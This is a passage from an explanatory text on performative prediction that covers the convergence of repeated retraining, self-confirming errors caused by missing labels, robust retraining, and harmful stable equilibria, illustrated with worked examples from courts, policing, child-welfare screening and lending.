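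| Performatively optimal model, θₒ | θₒ minimizes PR(θ) | No other model has a lower error on the data that it produces itself |

The basic framework assumes that every record comes with its label, which isn't true of jailed defendants.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model needn't be optimal. In a numerical version of their example, two kinds of case are equally common. If the model predicted 50% for everyone, the event would happen in 60% of cases of the first kind and 40% of the second. A prediction 10 points above 50% raises the true rate by 2 points, and a prediction 10 points below lowers it by 2. The table shows the first kind of case, and the second is its mirror image.

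| Model | Prediction | Rate after deployment | Performative risk (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the old data | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 60% to 62%, then to 62.4%, until it settles at 62.5%, where it matches the actual rate. The optimal model's prediction is too high, but it pushes outcomes further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict, and this outweighs the inaccuracy. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the model has little influence on the data and the loss is well behaved. Neither stability nor optimality implies that the people affected are better off.

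### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem guarantees that retraining will settle on a single stable model if

ρ = ε × β / γ < 1.

The three constants describe the population's response and the loss function:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The theorem measures movement in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance you would have to shift the records to turn one dataset into the other. If a slight change in a bail score leads judges to release very different people, ε is large.
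- **Smoothness (β)** is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. The slope tells the developers' software which way to adjust the parameters, so with a large β, a small shift in the data pulls hard on the model.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. If γ is large, the loss is shaped like a narrow bowl, and the same pull moves the lowest point only a little.

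The proof compares two models and shows that retraining brings them closer together.

1. Take two models whose parameters are a distance Δ apart, and deploy each of them. By the definition of sensitivity, the two resulting datasets are at most εΔ apart.
2. Retrain on each dataset to get new models A and B. B is the best fit to the second dataset, so the average loss on that dataset has a slope of zero at B.
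3. Now measure the slope at B using the first dataset. The datasets differ by at most εΔ, so smoothness limits this slope to βεΔ.
4. On the first dataset, the lowest point is at A. Strong convexity means that the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from A. A slope of at most βεΔ therefore puts B within βεΔ/γ of A, which is ρΔ.

If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by at least that factor. A standard result, the Banach fixed-point theorem, then implies that exactly one model stays where it is under retraining, and that every starting point leads to it. (The full proof also covers models whose parameters have reached the edge of their allowed range.)

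The theorem also limits how long this takes.

| ρ | Rounds of retraining that guarantee a 99% reduction in the distance to the stable model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 459 |

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee can't be improved without further assumptions, because in some problems retraining converges as slowly as the guarantee allows. Patrol software that refits every night could complete 21 rounds in three weeks. A county that rebuilds its model every few years would need decades to complete as many, and much else about the county would change in that time.

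Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the loss is a straight line, so it has no curvature. The parameter θ can be anything from −1 to 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to y × θ. If the deployed θ is positive, so is the outcome, and θ = −1 has the lowest loss on that data. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the next model is 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. This happens however weakly the model influences the data.

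An institution can't easily check whether it meets the main condition. Its developers choose the loss function, so they can calculate β and γ, but ε depends on how officials and the public respond to models that nobody has deployed yet. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, who surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map. To collect one, researchers would have to deploy many models and record what followed each time, which could be very expensive or unethical. The experiments therefore rely on assumed responses. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, took real credit records and simulated applicants who adjust their finances to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and never settled when they responded very strongly.

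### What retraining converges to

The theorem doesn't describe the stable model that retraining finds. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, does so for a simpler kind of feedback, in which part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and the rest is proportional to the current prediction. With squared error as the loss, retraining then follows a short formula:

next prediction = stable signal + feedback strength × current prediction.

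Suppose residents of a certain kind of street report a crime during 6% of shifts, whatever the police do. Police patrol more where the forecast is higher and find more crime there, so each percentage point of forecast adds 0.8 percentage points to the recorded crime rate. The stable signal is 0.06 and the feedback strength is 0.8. If the first forecast is 0.10, the police will record crime at a rate of 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14, which becomes the next forecast. The next two forecasts are 0.172 and 0.198, and later ones approach 0.30.

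To find the end point, set the next prediction equal to the current one, which gives

stable prediction = stable signal / (1 − feedback strength) = 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.30.

The gap to 0.30 starts at 0.20, and each round multiplies it by 0.8. This is the rate in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, because β and γ are equal for squared error on a single number, which makes ρ equal to the feedback strength.

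The final forecast is five times the rate at which residents report crime, but it is correct, because the police record crime on 30% of shifts once they patrol that heavily. If residents report crime during 3% of shifts on another kind of street with the same feedback, its forecast will settle at 15%. Feedback has inflated both numbers, but the first is still twice the second, as in the residents' reports. This is the main reason Hardt is optimistic about retraining. The urn model without residents' reports had no stable signal, and the busier neighborhood eventually got every patrol.

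Retraining is guaranteed to preserve the order only if feedback is equally strong everywhere. If officers find less crime on the first kind of street, perhaps because more of it happens indoors, that street's feedback strength might be 0.5. Its forecast would then settle at 0.06 / 0.5, or 12%, below the other street's 15%, although its residents report twice as much crime. Hardt's formulas allow feedback to differ between kinds of case. Retraining still settles, but the final ranking depends on feedback as well as the signal.

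An institution whose feedback follows this formula could calculate the final forecast without waiting for retraining to settle. The first three forecasts were 0.10, 0.14 and 0.172, so the forecast rose by 0.04 and then by 0.032. Dividing the second change by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.10 from 0.14 gives the signal, 0.06, and the developers can then go straight to the final forecast of 0.30. The method needs plenty of data, since an error in either small difference would badly distort the ratio. It also fails if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds, because the developers couldn't tell that change from the effect of their own model.

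### Taming strong feedback

If the feedback strength is 1.2, the street's forecasts go from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.276 and 0.391, and they pass 1 in the seventh round. A probability can't exceed 1, so the response would have to change before then, but retraining won't settle while the formula holds. (Hardt avoids this limit in a version for logistic models, in which the same formula applies to the logarithm of the odds.)

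Hardt proves that regularization can make retraining settle even under such strong feedback. Regularization is a penalty that developers add to the loss to keep a model's predictions or parameters small, usually so that the model doesn't fit random noise in its training data. Hardt's penalty is a number δ times the square of the prediction, which changes the formula to

next prediction = (stable signal + feedback strength × current prediction) / (1 + δ).

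For positive feedback, retraining now settles whenever the feedback strength is below 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the street's forecasts go from 0.10 to 0.09 to 0.084, approaching 0.075. In the convergence theorem, the penalty increases γ, the curvature of the loss.

The drawback is that the forecasts are wrong. When the police act on a forecast of 7.5%, they record crime on 6% + 1.2 × 7.5%, or 15%, of shifts. With δ = 1, the settled forecast is always half the crime rate the police then record. A police force could still use these forecasts to rank streets where feedback is equally strong, but a court that jails people whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed cutoff needs the forecasts themselves to be accurate. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, are also wary of adding regularization until ρ falls below 1, because it can eliminate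 the stable models worth finding.

Hardt's results also assume that deployment never removes a kind of case from the data entirely. The results still hold if a kind of case becomes much rarer, because with unlimited data the best prediction for one kind of street doesn't depend on how many records come from other kinds. But if a court jails everyone with a certain kind of file, it gets no new labels for them, so the formula has no data for those cases.

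### How a cutoff can make retraining alternate

In the street example, a small change in the forecast leads to a small change in the records. Under a threshold policy, it can lead to a large one, and Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining then never settles.

Suppose every family will come to harm unless a child-welfare agency visits. The agency gives all families the same risk score and visits them all if the score is above 50%. The first model gives a score of 0%, so the agency visits nobody and every family comes to harm. The next model learns from those records and gives a score of 100%. The agency then visits everyone and no family comes to harm, so the model after that gives 0% again, and the scores keep alternating forever.

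No single score is stable here. Any score above 50% produces records with no harm, for which the best score is 0%. Any other score produces records for which the best score is 100%. Scores of 49.9% and 50.1% produce opposite data, so no finite ε describes the response and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common in practice. They cite a study of Wisconsin public schools in which a student's chance of graduating jumped at the score below which the school offered help. The problem is less severe across a whole population if scores are well spread out, because a small change in the model then moves only a few people across the cutoff and the overall data can change gradually. It is worst when many people score close to the cutoff and the agency's action has a large effect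 on them.

Training on older data can dampen these swings. Khorsandi and colleagues studied models trained on the average of the last two rounds of data, under assumptions that differ somewhat from those of the original theorem. In their setting, ordinary retraining also needs a ratio below 1 to settle. Averaging two rounds raised the limit to about 1.155, a modest gain, and the method doesn't require knowing how people respond.

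### Why one stable model can be hard to find

If the parameters have a limited range and the data change continuously with them, a stable model exists for the usual convex losses, even when ρ is far above 1. Retraining may not find one, though, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that there is probably no efficient method that does so in general.

They prove that finding a stable model, even approximately, is PPAD-complete once ρ exceeds 1 by more than a small margin. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution is sure to exist but may be very hard to find. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player would gain by changing only their own. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for finding stable models would also give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, which researchers have sought for decades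 without success.

Anagnostides and colleagues also show, without relying on this failure, that any method needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case if it learns about the problem only by retraining on data from models it has tried.

Finding a stable model can be hard even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model. Hardt's formula also describes a linear response, but it places no limits on the predictions, so solving linear equations gives the stable model. In the hard cases, each parameter must stay within a range, such as 0 to 1, and changing one parameter affects the best value of others. The solver has to work out which parameters end up at the edge of their range, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

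These worst-case results rule out a method that is guaranteed to find a stable model quickly for every institution with strong feedback, but a particular court's stable model could still be easy to find.

### Choosing among several models at random

Farina and Perdomo get around both problems, the missing stable model and the one that is too hard to find, by letting the institution use several models. For each case, it picks one of them at random. Such a mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture produces. If μ is the mixture, the condition is

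E[ℓ(Z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(Z; θ′)] for every alternative model θ′,

where both averages draw θ from μ and then draw Z from D(θ).

Not every mixture works. In the agency example, the institution could pick the 0% score half the time and the 100% score the other half. Both scores would always be wrong, so the average squared error would be 1, while a score of 50% on the same records would have an error of 0.25.

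Farina and Perdomo build the mixture with a no-regret learner. Regret is the total loss of the models a learner has used so far, minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret(T) = [ℓ₁(θ₁) + … + ℓ_T(θ_T)] − the smallest possible [ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓ_T(θ)] for a fixed θ.

Here T is the number of rounds, and ℓ₁ is the loss on the data from round 1. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks toward zero as T grows. For some losses, including squared error on a single number, a learner can achieve this simply by retraining each time on all the data so far instead of only the latest round.

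If the agency did this, its scores would be 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57% and so on, approaching 50%. Harm would occur in half of the rounds, so the best fixed score for those records would be 50%. A random choice among these models would therefore be close to stable, even though the agency would still alternate between visiting everyone and visiting nobody.

The main theorem is that for any no-regret learner, a random choice among its first T models is stable to within Regret(T)/T. In the proof, the learner's regret limits how much better a single model could have done on the records that came in. Those records may not represent what the models normally produce, but each model was fixed before its data arrived, so these errors average out to zero.

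The theorem needs no assumption about how people respond to a model, because the no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model and then picks the worst possible data for it. A population's reaction, however strong or abrupt, can't be worse than that.

Farina and Perdomo see this as explaining why common training methods don't usually cause runaway loops. The theorem can't show that for public institutions, because it guarantees only that no other model would fit the resulting records better, and those records can be one-sided. Choosing a model at random would also be awkward for a court, because two defendants with identical files could get different scores.

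### How many deployments it takes

A no-regret learner may also need to try a great many models, and an institution has to deploy each one to learn how people respond to it. The number of deployments can therefore be a tighter limit than data or computing power, the usual constraints in machine learning. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

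Farina and Perdomo found a method that reaches a stable mixture of models after roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε now stands for how far from perfectly stable the mixture may be. The method starts with the whole range of possible parameters. After each deployment, it uses the new data to rule out a large part of that range, stopping once the models tried so far can form a stable mixture. They also prove that, when the required precision is high, no method can do much better in the worst case.

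For a model with 126 inputs, like the second version of the Allegheny tool, the new method would need about 870 deployments to reach a precision of 0.001, ignoring constant factors. A no-regret learner would need between about 9,000 and a million, depending on the loss function. Even so, 870 deployments would take the platform more than 20 years. Software that refits every night would need less than two and a half years, provided that each day's records showed the full response to that day's model. Allegheny, which went through about three versions in its first few years, could never reach 870. If the required precision is low, the new method can need more deployments than a no-regret learner.

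If ρ is at most 1, an institution can replace the mixture with a single stable model by averaging the parameters of the models in it. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail to settle.

### Effects that build up over time

A distribution map depends only on the model now in use, not on earlier ones. In Allegheny, however, today's data also depend on earlier models, because an investigation can add to a family's record and raise the family's score in later years.

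*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next round's data from the current model and the previous round's data. Retraining has settled when it reaches a stable pair: a dataset that no longer changes while the model is in use, and a model that best fits that dataset.

A stable point is harder to reach when effects accumulate. Suppose a street has 1 recorded incident a year regardless of policing, and each incident in the forecast leads patrols to record another 0.6. If nothing carries over from earlier years, the next forecast is 1 + 0.6 × the current one, and the forecasts settle at 2.5. Suppose instead that 0.6 of each incident from the previous year also carries over, perhaps because past arrests lead officers to stop the same people again. Since each forecast equals the previous year's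 count, the next forecast is 1 + 1.2 × the current one, and the forecasts grow without limit. Brown and colleagues' general condition for settling is ε × (1 + β/γ) < 1. For squared error on a single number, this means that ε must be below 0.5 instead of 1.

An institution can also wait until people have finished responding to one model before it trains the next. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining also settles this way under similar conditions. In their simulation of loan applicants, some of whom reacted later than others, waiting generally let the model settle in fewer rounds of retraining, but it took longer overall. The right wait varies widely. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, while borrowers may take years to adapt to a lender's model. The Allegheny tool predicts removal within two years, so its developers need at least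 that long to see the outcomes of the cases that a new version influenced.

### When the world changes too

Crime and poverty also change for reasons unrelated to any model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) splits the data into a share that responds to the model and a share, α, that doesn't but may drift over time. The convergence condition becomes (1 − α) × εβ/γ < 1. If half of a police force's records come from residents whose reports don't depend on patrols, the condition allows a response up to twice as strong as before.

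When the outside share drifts, the stable model moves, and retraining can only follow it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra error from this lag is at most proportional to the initial gap plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well if the world changes slowly, but may work badly if it changes quickly and unpredictably. Drift also weakens the case for keeping old data. A police force that trains on many years of records will be less prone to swings caused by its own software, but slower to notice when crime has moved.

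## What if the model sees outcomes only for the cases it lets through?

The convergence results assume that every record has a label. A court never gets labels for the people it jails because of their scores, so its retraining can go wrong even if nobody reacts to the model.

Suppose a court sees two groups of defendants, A and B, and 20% of each group would fail to appear if released. The court releases everyone with a predicted failure rate below 30%. Its first model uses data on 20 past defendants from each group, all of whom were released. By chance, 2 of the 20 from group A failed to appear and 7 from group B did, so the model's starting estimates are 10% for A and 35% for B.

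Over the next year, the court hears 1,000 cases from each group. It releases everyone in group A, 200 of them fail to appear, and the next model's estimate for A rises to about 20%. It jails everyone in group B, including 800 people who would have appeared in court. Because it gets no new labels for group B, the estimate for B stays at 35% in this model and every later one. The usual accuracy check doesn't reveal the error because it covers only people the court released, all of whom belong to group A, whose estimate is now right.

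The 35% estimate is a self-confirming belief, meaning a false belief that leads to actions that never produce evidence against it. A false belief that leads to release gets corrected. If 40% of group A would have failed to appear, the court would have found out within a year and started jailing them. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh et al., 2021) describes the same asymmetry in lending, where a bank soon finds out if it wrongly accepts a kind of applicant but never finds out if it wrongly rejects one. After enough retraining, most of the court's remaining mistakes will therefore be jailing people it should have released.

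This is more likely to happen to small groups. If a group's true rate is 20%, an estimate based on 20 old cases has about a one-in-five chance of being 30% or higher. With 100 old cases, the chance is about 1%. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) applies the idea to employers who have no prejudice. If chance makes a minority look less skilled in the early data, employers hire mostly from the majority, and nobody learns that the early data were misleading.

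### Superstitions and slot machines

The term comes from game theory. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes an equilibrium in which each player acts sensibly given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, because the players never observe it.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions" and contrast them with a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas warned about. In their example, a ruler takes one of a peasant's four units of corn in peacetime and all four in wartime. An adviser notices that high taxes bring in more and recommends them permanently. The peasant stops planting, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler learns that the advice was bad. The 10% estimate for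 group A is a mistake of this kind, because the court acts on it and sees the result. But a government that rejects a good policy because of a superstition gets no new data about that policy, and can correct the belief only by experimenting. Fudenberg and Levine find that the mistakes Lucas warned about can still do more harm than superstitions when decision-makers are patient, because patient people experiment enough to escape their superstitions.

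Computer scientists study the same trap in bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. A greedy gambler always plays the arm with the best record. Suppose she has tried two arms once each, and the better one paid 0 while the worse one paid 1. The worse arm's average will always stay above 0, so she never plays the better one again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that greedy learning can still fail with substantial probability even with more initial trials.

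Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) show in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that, for problems with finitely many possibilities, a greedy learner can get stuck forever exactly when there is a "decoy". A decoy is a false account of the rewards that makes an inferior arm look best but is right about that arm's reward, so playing the arm never contradicts it. In the court example, the belief that 35% of group B would fail to appear is a decoy. It makes jail look like the better choice, and it is right about the outcome of jailing people, since no one in jail misses a court date.

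Outside knowledge can remove a decoy. If the court knew that the two groups' failure rates averaged 20%, it could work out group B's rate from its records on group A. A formula that correctly links different kinds of people can have the same effect, and Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning can succeed when cases are varied and a linear formula holds. But greedy learning almost always risks getting stuck if the learner knows only that similar cases have similar outcomes.

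Even the best possible learner can make more mistakes when labels are missing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, point out that parole decisions have the structure of a problem called apple tasting, in which a grower can check an apple only by biting it, and then can't sell it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, calculate the expected number of mistakes for the best learner when one of the rules it is considering is perfectly accurate. If the learner sees every label, the number of mistakes over T cases either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to T. With apple-tasting feedback, some problems that had a fixed limit no longer do, and their mistakes grow like √T, so quadrupling the number of cases roughly doubles the mistakes.

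### A proof with two kinds of applicant

Valdrighi and colleagues bring selective labels into the theory of performative prediction. They prove that retraining only on accepted cases, such as the loans a lender approved, can end at a model as far as possible from the one that full labels would give, even if the population never reacts to the model's predictions.

1. Applicants are of two types, x = 1 (10% of them) and x = −1 (90%). All of them would repay a loan, whatever the lender does.
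2. The model has one parameter, θ, which can be anything from 0 to some limit B. It predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender accepts anyone with a prediction of at least 50%.
3. If the lender had everyone's labels, the best θ would be 0. Raising θ improves the predictions for the 10% but worsens them for the 90%, so the average loss rises over the whole range. With θ = 0, the model predicts 50% for everyone, and the lender accepts them all.
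4. If the lender deploys any θ above 0, it accepts only the applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so a higher θ always fits their records better, and retraining chooses B.
5. With θ = B, the lender again accepts only those with x = 1, so every later round of retraining also chooses B.

If B is 5, the final model predicts a 99.3% probability of repayment for one type and 0.7% for the other. The lender rejects 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The population never changes, so its sensitivity ε is zero, and by the convergence theorem retraining with full labels would settle in one round.

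The model in this proof is crude. It has no constant term and θ can't be negative, so it can fit one type better only by predicting worse for the other. Even its best version gives people who are certain to repay a 50% chance of repaying. A more flexible model might escape this trap, but the lender couldn't tell from its accepted applicants whether the model had escaped. The estimate for group B shows that a court can also get stuck without using a formula like this one.

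### Limits on the missing labels

The institution still has the files of the people it rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues propose robust retraining, which uses these files along with a lower limit, l, and an upper limit, u, on each rejected person's probability of the outcome. Limits of 0 and 1 are always valid, but a narrower range is more useful.

To narrow the bounds, the researchers assume that the probability of failing to appear can change by at most L for each unit of difference between two files. Suppose the files of groups A and B are one unit apart and L is 0.15. Since 20% of group A fails to appear, the rate for group B must be between 5% and 35%.

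Each new model then minimizes the ordinary loss on released people plus a worst-case loss on jailed people. Let Δ be the loss if the event happens minus the loss if it doesn't. For a person whose probability is p, the expected loss is the loss without the event plus p × Δ. This is a straight line in p, so the worst case is always at l or u. To keep the objective smooth, the researchers use a slightly larger quantity:

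worst-case loss = loss without the event + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

If a logistic model can score group B separately, minimizing the strict worst case would give the group 35%, the end of its range closest to 50%, and the court would keep jailing everyone in it. The smoothed version gives about 23%, so the court would release them and learn the true rate. But if L were 0.30, the range would be 0% to 50% and the smoothed score would be just over 30%, so the court would keep jailing them. The "worst case" here is the worst prediction error, which isn't necessarily the worst result for a defendant.

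Valdrighi and colleagues also limit how far robust retraining can stray from the stable model that full labels would give. Let κ (kappa) be the largest possible gap between one round of robust retraining and one round with full labels. For a logistic model,

κ ≤ (R/γ) × (share of people rejected) × (average width of their ranges),

taking whichever deployed model makes the product of the last two terms largest. R is the largest size of a file, measured as the length of its list of inputs treated as a vector, and γ is the curvature of the loss. A round with full labels multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ, the ratio in the convergence theorem, and using ranges instead adds at most κ. Over many rounds, these additions sum to

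final distance ≤ κ/(1 − ρ).

Suppose a lender rejects 40% of applicants, the ranges for those rejected average 0.10 in width, and R/γ is 5. Then κ is at most 0.2, and the final distance is at most 0.4 if ρ is 0.5, or 2 if ρ is 0.9. With ranges of 0 to 1, these limits would be ten times as large. The result guarantees that robust retraining ends up within this distance of the stable model, but not that it settles on a single model.

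### Six lenders in a simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender. They used real data on credit scores and repayment to create 100,000 applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% white. A logistic model predicted each applicant's chance of repayment from credit score and race, with a penalty for giving the two groups different average predictions. The lender accepted anyone whose predicted chance was at least 50%.

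Applicants' credit scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, then changed by

ε × (true repayment probability − 0.5) × predicted repayment probability.

When ε = 50, someone with an 80% chance of repaying and a prediction of 90% would gain 13.5 points. The researchers compared six methods, retraining each model 400 times and repeating the experiment with 10 random seeds.

| Method | What it does about rejected applicants | Result |
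|---|---|---|
| Full labels | Uses their true outcomes, which no real lender has | Provides the stable model for comparison |
| Accepted only | Ignores them | Farther from the stable model than robust retraining |
| Pooling | Ignores them, but trains on the last three rounds of accepted applicants | Almost the same as accepted only |
| Expectation-maximization | Fills in their labels with the model's own predictions, then refits repeatedly | Farther from the stable model than robust retraining, but about as accurate as full labels when ε was 90 or 150 |
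| Doubly robust | Fills in labels using a second model and a correction | Diverged |
| Robust retraining | Uses ranges for their labels | Closest to the stable model, and about as accurate as full labels |

The ranges for rejected applicants quickly narrowed to about 10 percentage points and ended near 8, running from 16% to 24% on average. At ε = 50, robust retraining finished 0.212 from the stable model. It also came closest in a separate experiment where the model affected repayment itself. But the expectation-maximization results show that a model can be farther from the stable one without predicting worse, so a lender that cares mainly about accuracy has less reason to prefer robust retraining.

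The doubly robust method failed badly, probably because a fixed cutoff violates its assumptions. Like Coston and colleagues' doubly robust check, it corrects its predictions by dividing their errors by the chance that a case gets a label. With a cutoff, that chance is 1 for everyone accepted and 0 for everyone rejected, so there is no overlap. The researchers substituted the model's predicted probability of repayment for this chance. Suppose the method predicts 60% repayment for a group of accepted applicants who repay 70% of the time, and the substituted probability is 50%. The correction is 10/0.5, or 20 points, so the new labels average 80%, which is 10 points too high. Rejected applicants get no correction. This failure is little evidence against doubly robust methods where overlap holds, as Coston and colleagues assumed it did in Allegheny.

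Pooling comes from Khorsandi and colleagues, who designed it to make retraining settle faster when every label is visible. In their credit simulation, training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, particularly in the early rounds. But they also prove that pooling has the same stable models as ordinary retraining, so it doesn't change where a lender can settle. The same reasoning applies when the lender sees labels only for accepted applicants. If three versions of the model in a row reject the same kind of applicant, the pooled data still contain no labels for them, just as ten years of records would contain none for group B. Robust retraining also keeps old data, but uses them to limit what the missing labels could be.

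### A constant that accepted cases can't reveal

The main weakness of robust retraining is that the narrower ranges depend on L, which can't be determined from accepted cases, however many there are. The same is true of Γ, Mansouri's limit on how much hidden cases can differ from visible ones. Someone who knows the field could suggest a cautious value for L. Otherwise, Valdrighi and colleagues recommend exploring by accepting some applicants at random.

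They tried this in the simulation, where the true L was 0.15. Their procedure aims to overestimate L, to be safe, and it assumes a logistic formula that the simulated population doesn't quite follow. Its estimates averaged 0.457 from 200 random acceptances, 0.287 from 2,000 and 0.207 from 10,000. Using 0.287 increased the distance to the stable model from 0.212 to 0.363 but hardly affected accuracy. Setting L at half its true value reduced the distance to 0.159. That improvement was lucky, because when L is set too low, the ranges may exclude the truth and the guarantee no longer holds.

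All this evidence comes from one kind of simulated lender with a large supply of applicants, and the theory ignores sampling error. In the simulation, credit scores responded smoothly to the model's prediction, but if people respond to the loan decision itself, their behavior can jump at the cutoff. That jump may violate the sensitivity condition behind the distance bound.

The method also assumes that acceptance depends only on the score, so that accepted applicants have the same repayment rate as everyone else with the same file. When a judge can override the score using information that isn't in the file, released defendants may be safer than jailed ones with identical files, and ranges based on the released defendants may be wrong from the start.

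### The unexamined low scorers

In child-welfare screening and patrol, the self-confirming error is a score that is too low. Suppose 20% of reports about each of two kinds of family would lead to a child's removal if investigated, and an agency investigates only when the predicted rate is at least 15%. It starts with estimates of 35% for the first kind and 10% for the second. Investigations soon correct the 35% to 20%. The agency never investigates the second kind, so its estimate for them stays at 10%, and for every 1,000 reports about them it misses 200 that would have led to a removal. In practice, screeners can produce the missing labels by overriding low scores, as long as they do so for a representative sample of families.

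The effect of robust retraining depends on which outcomes the institution sees. When the agency knows little about a kind of family, wide ranges push their score toward 50%. In the agency's case, that puts them above the cutoff, so the agency visits them and learns the true rate. In the bail example, the same push could keep people in jail, where the court learns nothing about them.

In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a police department has four officers, each of whom can catch one crime a day, and three regions where 2, 1 and 4 crimes take place. It sends one officer to the first region, three to the second and none to the third. The officers catch one crime in each of the first two regions, so the region with the most crime has none on record. Reports from residents would add some of the missing crimes.

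The department can't count the five crimes it missed, but it knows that two of its officers caught nobody. The number of missed crimes always exceeds the number of idle officers by total crimes minus total officers (here 7 − 4 = 3), so on any given day the deployment with the fewest idle officers would also miss the fewest crimes. But the department sees how many officers are idle only under the deployment it chose, so it would have to try another to learn whether that one is better.

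## When is a model that has settled still harmful?

A performatively stable model fits the data it produces, but the institution using it can still be treating people badly. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easy to check, because developers only have to retrain the model on its own data and see whether it changes. To check that a model is performatively optimal, they would need to know what data every rival model would have produced.

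### Two accurate forecasts for the same families

Suppose a child-welfare agency uses a model to flag families whose predicted chance of a recorded finding of neglect is at least 25%. Caseworkers watch flagged families closely and record a finding in 40% of them, compared with 10% of unflagged families. All the families have identical files, so the model gives them all the same score.

If the first model predicts 20%, the agency flags nobody and records findings in 10% of families, so every later model predicts 10%. If the first model predicts 30%, the agency flags everybody and records findings in 40% of families, so every later model predicts 40%. The 10% and 40% forecasts are both accurate and stable, and which one the agency ends up with depends on the first model's prediction.

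That guess could come from how many of these families a county closely watched before it had a model. A county that watched 40% would have findings for 22% of the families, and its model would settle at 10%. A county that watched 60% would have findings for 28%, and its model would settle at 40%. Retraining turns a gap of six points into a gap of 30, and each county's records then match its own model's predictions.

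The records also can't show which county treats families better. The 30 extra findings per 100 families in the county that flags everybody could be real neglect that the county that flags nobody is missing, or they could be false or trivial findings imposed on families without justification. To find out which, the counties would need a measure that caseworkers don't produce, such as injuries recorded by hospitals.

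### Where retraining ends depends on where it starts

A stable model's region of attraction is the set of starting models from which retraining leads to it. In the example, one region contains all predictions below 25% and the other contains the rest. If the convergence theorem's condition held, every start would lead to the same model and there would be only one region, but the agency's cutoff breaks that condition.

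Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, simulate a company that learns whom to hire from its past employees. The two groups of applicants are equally productive, and the company sees a noisy measure of each person's productivity. If a group makes up less than 30% of hires, fewer of its members apply in the next round. If it makes up more, its applications rise until it supplies half of the applicants.

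They ran the simulation once starting with a hiring rule that favored this group and once starting with a rule that disfavored it. After 300 rounds, neither rule used group membership, but the group's applications had dwindled at the company that began by disfavoring it. An auditor who examined only the final hiring rules would find nothing wrong with either company.

Dong and Ratliff also give a way to find part of a region of attraction. It treats the performative risk as a landscape, where lower ground means lower error, and floods one valley. If the pool has only one low point, an institution that starts anywhere in it and moves steadily downhill will reach that point. Ordinary retraining doesn't move straight downhill because it ignores the model's effect on the data, but they prove that retraining in small steps still ends near the low point if the ignored effect is weak enough. An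 institution would need to know its distribution map to draw this landscape, so the method has limited practical use.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

2 × L × ε / γ.

Here ε and γ are the sensitivity and curvature from the convergence theorem, and L is the most the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. If L = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 2, the two models' parameters are at most 0.1 apart.

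The bound is less reassuring when L or ε is large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. In a numerical version, the parameter θ can be anything from −10 to 10, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is

θ²/2 − θz, which equals (θ − z)²/2 − z²/2.

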